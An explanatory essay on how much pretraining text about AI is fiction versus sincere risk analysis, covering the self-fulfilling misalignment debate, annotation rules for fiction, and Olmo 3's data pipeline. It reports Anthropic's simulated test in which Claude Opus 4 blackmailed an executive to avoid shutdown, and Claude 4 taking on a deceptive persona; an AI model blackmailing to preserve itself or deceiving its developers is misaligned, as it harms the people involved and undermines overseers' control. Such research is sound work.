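# Measuring how much pretraining text about AI is fiction and how much is sincere risk analysis

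## Pretraining text and the dispute over what taught models about AI

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Anthropic's assistant Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on such models. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, called the corpus. Some of that text is about artificial intelligence, including novels in which a ship's computer turns against the crew, news reports about chatbots, papers on how AI systems might deceive their makers, and forum essays predicting that they will. Researchers, AI companies and their critics disagree about whether this writing teaches models to behave badly. Those who think it does also disagree about which kind of writing is responsible, and they have argued with almost no figures for how much of each kind there is.

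### From web pages to an assistant

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is the unit of text a model processes. It is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and averages about three quarters of an English word. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and pretraining reduces the average penalty over the whole corpus. A token from a film synopsis counts as much in that average as a token from a technical paper. That is a good reason to start by counting tokens, though equal weight in the average doesn't guarantee equal effect on behaviour.

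Most pretraining text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a public archive, has stored hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008. Several open corpora that researchers study, such as C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, derive largely from it.

The models trained from scratch in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) illustrate how much training stages can differ in size. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of general web text, or roughly 375 billion words. Midtraining then used 50 billion tokens of selected material: long documents, higher-quality web text and some multiple-choice questions. Finally, post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant with intended behaviour, used 2.15 million example conversations (about 4 billion tokens over two passes), then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Commercial developers usually add a good deal of reinforcement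 learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. So nearly all the human writing about AI that reaches a model does so before post-training begins.

There are two main accounts of how training on text about AI could change how a model acts when it is the AI. In the first, a model learns to imitate people and fictional characters, including science-fiction robots, because it has to do so to predict stories and conversations well. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, from February 2026, calls these imitated characters personas. On this account, post-training refines one persona, the Assistant, without changing its basic nature. Because the Assistant is an AI, it could take on traits from the best-known AIs in the corpus, which include HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Anthropic describes these as "concerning baggage". The company is confident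 that personas explain an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that they explain all of it or that they will continue to do so as post-training grows.

The other account is that models learn about AI from plain statements. Models can learn a claim from one document and act on it in an unrelated setting, which researchers call out-of-context learning. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an example. Researchers trained a model on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When a prompt then identified the model as Latent's AI, it replied in German. In the same way, a model trained on many statements that advanced AIs resist shutdown might resist shutdown itself.

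The first and second accounts correspond only loosely to fiction and research, respectively. Safety researchers publish long transcripts and scenarios with AI characters, and novels make many unqualified claims about what machines are like.

Both accounts lead to the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, which is that text depicting misaligned AI makes the models trained on it less aligned. An AI is misaligned when it acts against what its developers or users intend. Tice and colleagues, who found some support for the hypothesis in small models, take the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" from Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Their definition doesn't specify the kind of text, but in a footnote they say the discourse they mean ranges from fictional depictions of AI to technical safety literature.

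### Who blames which text

Much of the dispute concerns a single test. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*, researchers put models in charge of email at a fictional company. The messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs, and models from other developers did the same at high rates. The test was a simulation, and Anthropic reported no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments.

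In May 2026 Anthropic published three versions of its explanation, which differ in meaning. The technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), proposes that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what pretraining led it to expect of an AI, and that it "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories". On the social network X, Anthropic instead blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Its version for general readers, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, attributes the behaviour to "the pre-trained model" and does not single out any kind of text.

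Journalists interpreted the message on X differently. Euronews (2026) took it to mean "fictional stories about artificial intelligence on the internet". The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) also named only fiction, although the article quoted both wordings. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) added Reddit threads about Skynet and "earnest think-pieces about misalignment". Futurism's *Blame Game* gave the broadest reading, which included journalism, speculation, fiction and social media posts. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026) presented the message alongside Turner's work and concluded that the social return to "a positive world view" had never been higher, which applies to essayists and columnists at least as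 much as to novelists.

Four months earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had noted that the training data include "many science-fiction stories involving AIs rebelling against humanity" and written that these "could inadvertently shape their priors or expectations about their own behavior". This claim is weaker than the one made in May, and it is one example in a list of ways a model might go wrong. Others are that a model might push a moral idea to an extreme, such as exterminating people because they eat animals, or might conclude that it is in a video game whose object is to defeat all other players. Amodei returns to the theme when he suggests that a taste for power might be a personality "emerging from fiction or pre-training", a phrase that could cover almost any text.

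Turner points instead to sincere risk analysis, meaning texts in which writers make earnest claims about how real AI systems do or may cause harm. According to Transformer, he finds it suspicious how closely many observed forms of misalignment match those that blog posts and research papers had described in advance. The match has at least three possible explanations: the writers may have been right, researchers may find these behaviours because these are the ones they look for, or the writing may have helped to produce them. Turner calls the last explanation "pretty hypothetical" but thinks the mechanism is probably real.

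A contributor to LessWrong, a forum where much writing about AI risk appears, took the argument further in 2026. The contributor called safety research "an unusually concentrated source" of text about AIs that deceive people, scheme and escape control, and said companies should filter out much of it, along with hostile-AI stories and a lot of general talk about AI.

The strongest dissent comes from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI development goes badly. Readers had told the group that publishing the scenario might help bring it about. Its reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that "anything we write is a drop in the ocean" because thousands of stories about good AIs and thousands about bad ones already exist. The group also regards pretraining as a minority influence on a model's values. It observes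 that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant that post-training aims for and hardly at all like the Terminator.

That second argument does not fully answer the claim Kutasov and colleagues made a year later, which concerns situations that post-training failed to cover. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, while the blackmail test gave the model tools and let it act alone. The group that made the drop-in-the-ocean argument also concedes in a footnote that a text might matter more if a later model recognised itself in it. Something close to this has happened. Transformer reports that Anthropic found during training that Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's published research transcripts, which must have been a tiny part of its training data.

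### The quarrel over Anthropic's evidence

*Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, a 2026 forum post from within the safety community, disputes Anthropic's message on X. The post uses "hyperstition" for the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it into existence. It objects that the research behind the message was mostly about something else. The most effective training in that research had Claude give users thoughtful advice on ethical dilemmas, and this worked better than stories about admirable AIs.

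In the discussion below the post, the writer put the objection more sharply. The behaviour came from pretraining in some sense, since a model must have learned somewhere what blackmail is. But Anthropic had specifically named text that portrays AI as evil, and the same results fit at least two other explanations. Perhaps the model drew on the many stories in which one human blackmails another, and cast itself as the employee about to lose his job. The scenario strongly encourages this by including a secret affair in the inbox. Or perhaps reinforcement learning had given the model a weak drive towards power, and blackmail looked like a way to get some. In either case, training on a large number of uplifting stories could have overwhelmed the tendency.

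Other commenters replied that Anthropic had supplied partial evidence. Kutasov and colleagues compared three hypotheses about the bad behaviour: that post-training rewarded it by accident, that it spread from some other part of training, and that safety training left gaps. They also showed that new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, and that gains from training on documents like these survived later reinforcement learning. Expectations from pretraining can therefore plausibly drive such behaviour. One commenter called the evidence useful "though not conclusive" and added that a remedy need not mirror the cause. Ethical advice may be the better remedy even if stories caused the misbehaviour.

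That last point is correct, and it weakens Anthropic's argument too. If a fix does not identify the cause, then the success of benevolent stories does not show that malevolent ones caused the problem. The technical account mentions science fiction between two experiments, one that changed the AI's name and one that added the new stories. Neither compares science fiction with news, forum essays or research papers. Even the defenders in the thread allowed that Anthropic had not shown stories about misaligned AI to be the cause. Of the company's three wordings, the evidence best supports the vaguest, which blames the pre-trained model without specifying a kind of text.

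*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* warns that the broad version of the claim puts pressure on critics of AI companies to keep quiet, and shifts responsibility from the firms that choose the data to the people who wrote it. The wording also affects what a company should remove. The post weakly favours leaving stories about deranged AIs out of pretraining, but opposes removing essays on instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gain power. That advice suits a developer who believes the science-fiction claim, but it would leave in the texts that concern a developer who shares Turner's worry.

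### Different claims, different figures

"Fiction" and "safety writing" are kinds of text, while "internet text that portrays AI as evil" is defined by its portrayal of AI and can include text of any kind. The numbers below are invented for an imaginary corpus, only to show how much the claims can differ.

| Kind of AI text | Tokens | Part that depicts misaligned AI | Tokens that depict misaligned AI | Share of all such tokens |
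|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 100 million | 30% | 30 million | 47.6% |
| Sincere risk analysis | 10 million | 80% | 8 million | 12.7% |
| News and everything else | 500 million | 5% | 25 million | 39.7% |

In this corpus, safety writing is the most concentrated source of depictions of misaligned AI, at 80%, as the LessWrong contributor claimed, but it is also the smallest source. Fiction supplies more of these depictions than any other kind of text, which is consistent with the technical account. But more than half of the text depicting misaligned AI is not fiction, so "internet text" better describes what the model read. Fiction makes up 16% of all AI text, but that figure doesn't bear directly on any of these claims, because most of the fiction here shows AIs behaving well or at least harmlessly.

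An essay of 30,000 words comes to about 40,000 tokens, which is 0.000008% of a corpus of 500 billion tokens and 0.4% of the 10 million tokens of risk analysis in the table. The genre as a whole can matter a great deal even if both figures are right. A single author can therefore take reassurance from the AI Futures argument that one essay is a drop in the ocean, but a company can learn very little from it about what to do with the genre. The participants' rough counts don't help much either. AI Futures refers to thousands of stories about bad AIs, while Transformer refers to "thousands, likely millions" of items on rogue AI, counting stories, research and discussions together.

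No published study appears to break down the AI text in a pretraining corpus by kind. The nearest figure is from Tice and colleagues, whose keyword filter flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data without separating fiction, news and research. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) closely examines how people talk about AI, but only in newspaper articles and posts from verified Twitter accounts, which it selects with search terms as broad as "big data" and "bot". It doesn't cover novels, research papers or forum essays, and newspapers and tweets don't show how much of each a model is trained on. Other researchers have sorted samples from several training corpora by political leaning and studied the narrative features of Dolma, a corpus of 3 trillion tokens. Classifying a sample from a corpus of that size is therefore practical, given categories that fit the question.

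## Deciding what counts as fiction and what counts as sincere risk analysis

The people in this dispute talk about "science fiction", "internet text" and safety writing as if each category had clear boundaries. Counting them requires rules precise enough that two annotators working independently would label the same text the same way. Most of the difficulty is in defining fiction.

### Four labels for every text

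The scheme below gives each text four separate labels because a single list of kinds, such as fiction, news, papers and forum essays, mixes what an author is doing with where the text appeared. A short story on a safety forum, for example, would belong in two places on that list.

| Axis | Question for the annotator | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Is the text about an AI system, real or imagined? | Yes; passing mention; no |
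| Stance | Does the author assert the content or invent it? | Asserted about the world; asserted about a fiction; invented; mixed; undecidable |
| Venue | Where did it appear? | Story outlet (novels, story magazines, fan-fiction sites); news; academic paper; forum; other |
| Portrayal | How does the AI behave? | Misaligned; aligned; neutral |

Fiction is any text whose stance is labeled "invented". For texts that make assertions about the world, annotators also answer yes or no to whether the author claims that real AI systems do or may cause harm. If the answer is yes, the text is sincere risk analysis. The portrayal label can't replace this question, because a text can warn about AI that isn't misaligned. For example, a drone that kills whomever a dictator selects is doing what its user intends, so it isn't misaligned, but an article warning about such drones is still risk analysis. A news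 report about a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice also counts as risk analysis, though researchers can use the venue label to count news separately.

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) is a good precedent for separate axes. It labelled a web corpus of 200 billion tokens once by topic and once by format, with 24 categories each. The two sets of labels were almost independent, with a normalised mutual information of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (complete overlap). Its guidelines for awkward pages count editorials as nonfiction writing rather than news, count newspaper interviews as transcripts, and label a page with several formats by the most prominent one. That last rule also works for venue and portrayal. But format can't replace stance, because the transcript category covers both court hearings and films and so would not separate sworn testimony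 from the dialogue of *The Terminator*.

### Why style can't settle it

The philosopher John Searle set out the standard argument in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975). Searle compares a *New York Times* report about property taxes with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which a lieutenant potters in a garden outside Dublin in 1916. The words in both passages have their ordinary meanings, but the writers take on different commitments. Someone who makes an assertion is committed to its truth, must be able to give evidence or reasons for it, and must believe it. The assertion should also tell readers something they don't obviously know already. These rules bind the reporter but not Murdoch, who pretends to make assertions without intending to deceive, much as a player of charades pretends to be Nixon.

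Searle concludes that no property of the words themselves identifies a text as fiction, because fiction is a kind of pretending and pretending depends on intention. In practice, an annotator can suppose that the events in a text never happened and never will, then ask whether the author would have made a mistake. The reporter who wrote about Nixon would have made one if Nixon never existed, but Murdoch made none by inventing the lieutenant in her novel.

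The handbook entry *Fictionality* collects many of the signs of fiction that literary scholars have proposed, including access to other people's thoughts, more dialogue than a factual writer could account for, and characters with emblematic names. The critic Gérard Genette objected that all of these also appear outside fiction. They are typical of fiction but neither necessary nor exclusive to it, so annotators can use them as hints but can't rely on them to classify a text.

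Later theorists mostly agree with Searle that the words alone don't decide the matter, but they reject the idea of pretence. In *Fictionality as Rhetoric*, Richard Walsh objects that calling fiction pretence describes only what a novelist is not doing. The idea also fits badly with novels that openly remark on being novels, since such a remark has no serious assertion to imitate. For Walsh, fiction is a way of communicating, and readers who recognise it stop expecting direct information and look for the point elsewhere. James Phelan (2016), in *Local Fictionality within Global Nonfiction*, adopts a definition of fictionality as intentionally signalled invention. Because the signal separates fiction from lying, a hoax article about a rogue AI counts as a false assertion.

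Phelan (2024), in *Characters Are Synthetic Constructs*, adds that fiction writers also seek to intervene in the world, though indirectly. This matters for classification because many stories about AI are warnings, and a novelist who hopes to frighten readers about real machines is still writing fiction.

All three theorists make the decision depend on what the author was doing, which an annotator can't see. The evidence for it is often outside the main text, in the title, the site, the tags or an author's note. Literary theorists call this material the paratext, and Walsh (2020), in *Exploring Fictionality*, regards it as part of what makes fiction intelligible as fiction. Text extracted from web pages often lacks it, so annotators should see the web address and the whole document wherever these survive. Even for the simpler task of classifying format, the accuracy of Wettig and colleagues'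 classifier fell from 91.8% to 88.9% without the web address.

### Telling a story without making it up

Narrative is easier to detect than fiction, but measuring it can't replace measuring fiction. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) scored about 13 million three-sentence passages from the Dolma corpus on features such as conflict, sensory detail and how far the passage follows one character's perspective. They treat narrative as a matter of degree, and none of their features records whether the events are invented.

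Reddit posts and books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright works, scored high on perspective and conflict and lower on how firmly they fix events in time. Wikipedia showed the opposite pattern. Among formats, creative writing scored high on perspective, but so did personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections. A filter for storytelling would therefore collect many user reviews and other personal accounts along with novels about robots.

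Fiction can also be mistaken for sincere writing. Bram Stoker wrote *Dracula* as a series of diaries, letters and newspaper cuttings, and Conan Doyle wrote most of the Sherlock Holmes stories as Dr Watson's recollections of cases. An invented incident report from an AI laboratory could have almost no narrative features and still be fiction.

### Rulings on seven hard cases

| Text | Stance | Venue | AI shown | Counts as |
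|---|---|---|---|---|
| The *AI 2027* scenario | Asserted, with an invented story inside | Other | Misaligned | Sincere risk analysis |
| The paperclip maximiser, in an argument | Asserted, with an invented case inside | Academic paper or forum | Misaligned | Sincere risk analysis |
| A review or plot summary of *2001* | Asserted about a fiction | News or other | Misaligned | Neither |
| A short story posted on LessWrong | Invented | Forum | As in the story | Fiction |
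| A news item that opens with the Terminator | Asserted about the world | News | As in the system it covers | Risk analysis only if it claims harm |
| A published transcript of a model scheming in a test | Asserted, with an invented scenario inside | Academic paper or other | Misaligned | Sincere risk analysis |
| A role-play log | Invented | Forum or other | As in the game | Fiction |

*AI 2027* is hard to classify because the theorists disagree about texts like it. Phelan counts what-ifs, models and thought experiments as fictionality. Walsh, in *Fictionality as Rhetoric*, excludes hypothetical scenarios and narratives about the future because their point still depends on informing the reader. An earlier article by Phelan, Walsh and Henrik Skov Nielsen listed what-if projections and thought experiments as examples of fictionality, but Walsh now regards that list as showing where fictionality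 tends to occur, not as a definition.

The mistake test supports Walsh's view. The scenario follows an invented company, and nobody would correct the authors for inventing it. But if AI development takes a very different course, readers will say the forecast was wrong and hold the authors responsible. The amount of invented detail doesn't change this. Eileen John's *The experience of fiction* (2022) cites the philosopher Stacie Friend for the point that how much of a work is made up doesn't settle whether people read it as fiction.

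Phelan's position only partly conflicts with this ruling, since he accepts that authors can use invented passages in nonfiction. The disagreement mainly affects counts of passages. Annotators should flag every asserted text that contains an invented case, so that anyone who prefers Phelan's view can reclassify those passages and see how much the totals change.

The paperclip maximiser gets the same flag. It is an imaginary AI whose goal is to make paperclips, and it turns everything, including people, into material for them. In an essay, it supports the claim that a harmless-sounding goal could lead to disaster, and the author can be wrong about that. Someone who writes a story or a game about it isn't asserting anything, so the word "paperclip" doesn't determine whether a text is labelled fiction or sincere risk analysis.

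A plot summary of *2001* is what Searle calls serious discourse about fiction. His example is the statement that Sherlock Holmes never married, which is true of the stories, though there was no real Holmes, and which a reader can check against Conan Doyle. Likewise, a statement that HAL kills most of the crew is neither fiction nor risk analysis, because the writer is not inventing a story or making a claim about real machines. There may be a lot of this writing, since one famous film can prompt thousands of reviews, summaries and arguments. People who blame science fiction for a model's behaviour may well want to include it, because a model could learn about HAL from a summary. Counting these texts separately leaves that choice open. If a reviewer goes on to say that real AIs will behave like HAL, that passage is an assertion about the world.

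A story posted on LessWrong is clearly fiction, but it is easy to miscount. A researcher who downloads the forum and treats all of it as safety writing will count the story as sincere risk analysis, and one who collects text only from fiction sites will miss it. The author may sincerely believe that something similar will happen, but that doesn't make the story an assertion. An afterword in which the author states that belief would be one. Searle similarly treats the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, as a real claim by Tolstoy inside a novel.

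The news item gets its label from its main subject. An article about a new chip or a new law doesn't count as depicting misaligned AI just because its first paragraph includes a picture of the Terminator. In a count by passage, only that paragraph is labeled "asserted about a fiction".

A transcript of an AI safety test can look like fiction because much of it is made up. In Anthropic's blackmail test, for instance, the researchers invented the company, the emails and the affair. But they assert that a real model produced the replies, and it would be research fraud if they had written the replies themselves. How annotators classify such transcripts matters to the dispute about blame. Some transcripts reportedly gave Claude 4 a deceptive persona, and anyone who classed them as fiction would attribute that effect to storytellers. If someone reposts a transcript with no explanation, an annotator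 may be unable to tell it from a story and should mark it undecidable.

In a role-play log, a user and a chatbot might act out an AI's escape from its makers. The user is plainly pretending, in Searle's nondeceptive sense. Whether a chatbot can intend or pretend anything is an open question, so the label should depend on the intent of the person who set up the role-play. If a user instead posts the log as proof of what the chatbot secretly wants, the post is labeled "asserted", with the flag, even if the claim is poorly founded.

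### Documents, passages and tokens

Two researchers can agree on every label and still report very different shares of fiction. For example, a corpus might contain one novel of 120,000 tokens and 100 news articles of 1,200 tokens each. In passages of 300 tokens, the novel and the news would come to 400 passages each. An AI character might appear in a quarter of the novel's passages, while half the articles are about AI throughout and the other half mention it in one passage out of four.

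| Unit | Fiction | News | Fiction's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| All tokens in those documents | 120,000 | 120,000 | 50.0% |
| Passages about AI | 100 | 250 | 28.6% |
| Tokens in passages about AI | 30,000 | 75,000 | 28.6% |

All of these figures are correct. The document count suits a question about how many authors have written about AI, but it is a poor guide to how much of each kind a model is trained on. The weakness of counting all the tokens in each document is that one annotator could reduce fiction from half the total to nothing by deciding that the novel isn't really "about AI".

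The best procedure is to label stance and venue for each document, label subject and portrayal for each passage, and report the results in tokens. Annotators need to judge stance from the whole document first because a short extract seldom reveals it. Three sentences about a lieutenant in a garden, for example, could come from fiction or a memoir. Johnson and colleagues could score three sentences at a time because they were scoring perspective and conflict, which show up at that scale. Where a document mixes stances, annotators can relabel the passages that differ from the rest.

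Published figures for fiction vary with what is counted. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites a count by the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. Creative writing makes up 1.9% of the web corpus of Wettig and colleagues. These figures don't conflict, because the first is a share of book titles and the second is a share of web text. Neither is specific to text about AI.

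### Two annotators and a table

We can test whether the rules work by having two people use them to label the same texts without conferring, then comparing the labels. The table below shows invented stance labels from annotators A and B for 100 texts about AI, leaving out mixed and undecidable ones.

| | B: invented | B: asserted about the world | B: asserted about a fiction | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
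| **A: invented** | 16 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| **A: asserted about the world** | 2 | 62 | 1 | 65 |
| **A: asserted about a fiction** | 2 | 6 | 7 | 15 |
| **B's total** | 20 | 70 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 16 + 62 + 7 = 85 texts, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.85. That flatters them, because two people who both label most texts "asserted about the world" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Agreement by chance, p_e, is what would result if each annotator handed out labels at random but in the same proportions as before:

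p_e = (0.20 × 0.20) + (0.65 × 0.70) + (0.15 × 0.10) = 0.51

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.85 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Johnson and colleagues reached a mean kappa of 0.68 on how pairs of events relate in time and cause, after calibrating their annotators over several months, so 0.69 would be a respectable result for a judgement like this one. But the estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 100 texts. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.84, and halving that width would take about 400 texts.

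The separate cells are more useful than the overall score. The annotators agreed on 16 of the 24 texts that at least one of them labeled "invented", but on only 7 of the 18 that at least one labeled "asserted about a fiction". The largest disagreement was over 6 texts that A thought were about a fiction and B thought were about the world, perhaps news items that begin with a film. The remedy is to write a clearer rule for that case and test it on new texts, since the annotators have already discussed the old ones.

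Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators each label 3 of 100 texts as fiction, but only one text gets that label from both. They agree on 96 texts, yet kappa is 0.31. Fiction may well be that rare in a random sample of text about AI, so the test sample should include extra fiction, and its makeup should be reported with the result.

No rule will classify every text. Marie-Laure Ryan, in *Gradual or Binary*, discusses Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*, subtitled "A True Account", as a hybrid of fact and fiction, while Searle calls it nonfiction. Walsh suggests classifying a whole work by its dominant mode, but admits that this is sometimes hard to judge. When the boundary is visible, as between a story and its afterword, annotators should split the tokens between the two categories. They should keep the "mixed" label for texts that combine invention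 and assertion in every paragraph.

Mixed and undecidable texts should stay in the total. Suppose that a sample of a million tokens about AI contains 160,000 that are invented, 700,000 asserted about the world, 80,000 asserted about a fiction, 20,000 mixed and 40,000 undecidable. Dropping the last two groups gives fiction a share of 17.0%, but that figure is falsely precise. The labels support only a range, from 16% if none of those tokens are fiction to 22% if all of them are.

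## Choosing the corpus and weighting what a model actually reads

After agreeing on labels, researchers have to choose a body of text to apply them to. The public web is the right choice for studying what people have written about AI, but nobody has a complete copy of it. A raw crawl contains whatever a program could download, including spam and many duplicate pages. Researchers discard most of the crawl to produce a filtered corpus. To turn that corpus into a training mix, developers decide how much of each part to use and how often to repeat it.

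Only the training mix shows what a model read. When Anthropic blames science fiction for Claude's behaviour, the relevant text is Claude's training mix, which the company hasn't published, so outsiders have to use an open model as a stand-in. Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers released all the training data, is a good candidate. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step from web crawl to final training mix.

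### One story's route into Olmo 3

Olmo 3's pretraining data, Dolma 3, draws on 104 snapshots that Common Crawl took between 2013 and 2024, which together hold 252.6 billion documents. A short story about a runaway AI posted on a personal website in 2014 might appear in many of the snapshots.

Software first extracts the plain text from each page. Simple rules then discard documents that are too short, too long, too repetitive, too full of symbols or not in English. The length limits alone removed about 40% of all documents. A short story or a novel posted chapter by chapter will probably pass, but a whole novel on a single page might not. After these rules, 38.7 billion documents remained, about 15% of the crawl.

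Deduplication comes next, in three rounds. The first keeps one copy of each identical text, which cut the total to 12.8 billion documents. Most of the duplicates came from different snapshots, because Common Crawl revisits the same pages. The second round compares short sequences of tokens to find near-copies. It treats two documents as duplicates if they share about 80% of the sequences found in either one, and it keeps the most recently crawled version. The third removes long passages that recur across documents, such as standard headers and footers. It took out 14% of the remaining text and left 9.7 billion documents.

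Deduplication can greatly change the balance between kinds of text. In a raw crawl, a story that stayed online for ten years counts many times, while a news article that disappeared after a month may count once. A news agency's report might appear on hundreds of newspaper sites, and deduplication should reduce it to a few copies. But a thousand summaries of *The Terminator* by different people can all survive, because each is worded differently. So a count from a raw crawl probably overstates syndicated news relative to discussion of films.

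Olmo 3's developers then sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics and split each topic into 20 quality tiers, making 480 groups. A fast classifier assigned the topics and matched the reference labels on about 76% of test pages. Quality was scored by a second classifier, trained to give higher scores to text that resembles conversations with chatbots or answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.

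None of the 480 groups is set aside for fiction. The topics come from Wettig and colleagues, who classify a book excerpt about a first date under social life, not literature. By the same rule, the story about a runaway AI might be classified under science and technology, or under software. The Allen Institute for AI, which built Olmo 3, publishes the web pages in folders named by topic and quality tier, so anyone who wants to count stories has to run a separate classifier for format.

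### Stories, news and papers in web text

Wettig and colleagues ran such a classifier on their own web corpus. Topics range from entertainment, at 8.1% of tokens, to adult content, at 1.1%, with politics at 7.9%, literature at 4.9%, and science and technology at 4.1%. Formats are much less even, with personal blogs making up 22.9% of the corpus and FAQ pages 0.4%.

They also measured what happens when a quality filter selects about 30 billion of the corpus's 200 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu's filter scores pages for educational value, and the DCLM filter scores them for resemblance to a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

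| Format | Before quality filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Essays and other nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |

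The choice of filter can reverse which genre is more common. The unfiltered corpus has nearly five times as much news as creative writing, but after DCLM filtering it has more creative writing than news. FineWeb-Edu leaves more than seven times as much academic writing as creative writing, while DCLM leaves slightly less academic writing than creative writing. DCLM kept about 43% of the creative writing in the corpus and FineWeb-Edu about 10%, though each filter kept 15% of the text overall.

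Dolma 3's quality classifier was trained on two of the same reference sets as DCLM's, so it may favour stories too. This is only a guess, because Ettinger and colleagues don't report formats.

These formats roughly match the categories in the dispute. Creative writing includes poems and song lyrics as well as stories and chapters of novels. An essay on a safety forum could be classified as a discussion forum, a personal blog or nonfiction. A press release from an AI company belongs to a separate format for organisations' own news, which accounts for another 3.4%.

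More importantly, the shares cover text on every subject, and most of it has nothing to do with AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that 0.5% of creative writing and 5% of academic writing were about AI. AI stories would then make up 0.0095% of the unfiltered corpus and AI papers 0.135%, a ratio of about 1 to 14, even though creative writing as a whole is 70% as large as academic writing. Researchers can use the table to see how a filter treats stories in general, but they still have to find the AI text before they can measure its composition.

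### Reweighting for test scores

Sorting the pages by topic lets developers choose how much of each topic to use. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method used by Olmo 3's developers. They train many small models on different mixes, score each model on a set of tests, and fit a formula that predicts test performance from the mix. They then look for the mix with the best predicted performance. The paper's experiments used 52 tests, covering mathematics, code and question answering.

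Preserving fiction or news is not a direct goal of this procedure. The figures below come from an experiment by Chen and colleagues, not from Olmo 3's final mix. The first column shows shares in proportion to the available text. The other two show mixes produced by the method, one computed from scratch and one with a shortcut that reused parts of an earlier mix.

| Part of the data | In proportion to supply | Computed from scratch | With the shortcut |
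|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages on literature | 5.8% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Web pages on entertainment | 7.1% | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| Web pages on politics | 9.8% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Web pages on science and technology | 6.8% | 7.7% | 8.9% |
| Papers from the preprint server arXiv | 0.3% | 3.7% | 2.3% |

The shortcut achieved 98% of the full computation's performance improvement, but its mix contains little more than half as much text on literature, a category that covers criticism, linguistics and philosophy more than novels. So developers with the same data and goals could easily train on quite different amounts of literature, even if they had no view about fiction.

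Wettig and colleagues optimised the mix of formats directly and got a more extreme result. The best predicted mix for two common tests together had 16.9% academic writing and 0.3% creative writing (stories, poems and lyrics), a ratio of 56 to 1 in tokens. When they optimised for only one of the tests, which measures common sense about everyday situations, academic writing fell to 1.9% and creative writing rose to 1.0%.

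### Counting passes

Ettinger and colleagues report these amounts in Olmo 3's pretraining mix after weighting. The last column is the amount in the mix divided by the supply.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 2.99 |
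| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.46 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.37 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

PDFs and arXiv papers together rose from 10.7% of the available tokens to 14.4% of the mix, while ordinary web pages fell from 87% to 76%. But the arXiv collection stops in April 2023, so the papers that appeared most often in training don't include recent safety research, although the PDFs run to December 2024.

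To find how much of one kind of text a model reads, multiply the tokens of that kind in each source by the number of passes over the source, then add up the results:

exposure of kind g = sum over sources s of (passes over s × tokens of g in s)

The number of passes over a source can be a fraction. At 0.55 passes, training either uses a little over half of the source's tokens once, or uses some parts several times and others not at all.

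The second case is the one that applies to Olmo 3's web pages. In each topic, the developers dropped the bottom 40% of text by quality. They sampled the rest along a rising curve, and no tier could average more than seven passes. At quality percentile x, written as a number from 0 to 1, the number of passes is

f(x) = C(x − 0.4)^p · e^(λ(x − 0.4)) for x ≥ 0.4, and 0 for lower x

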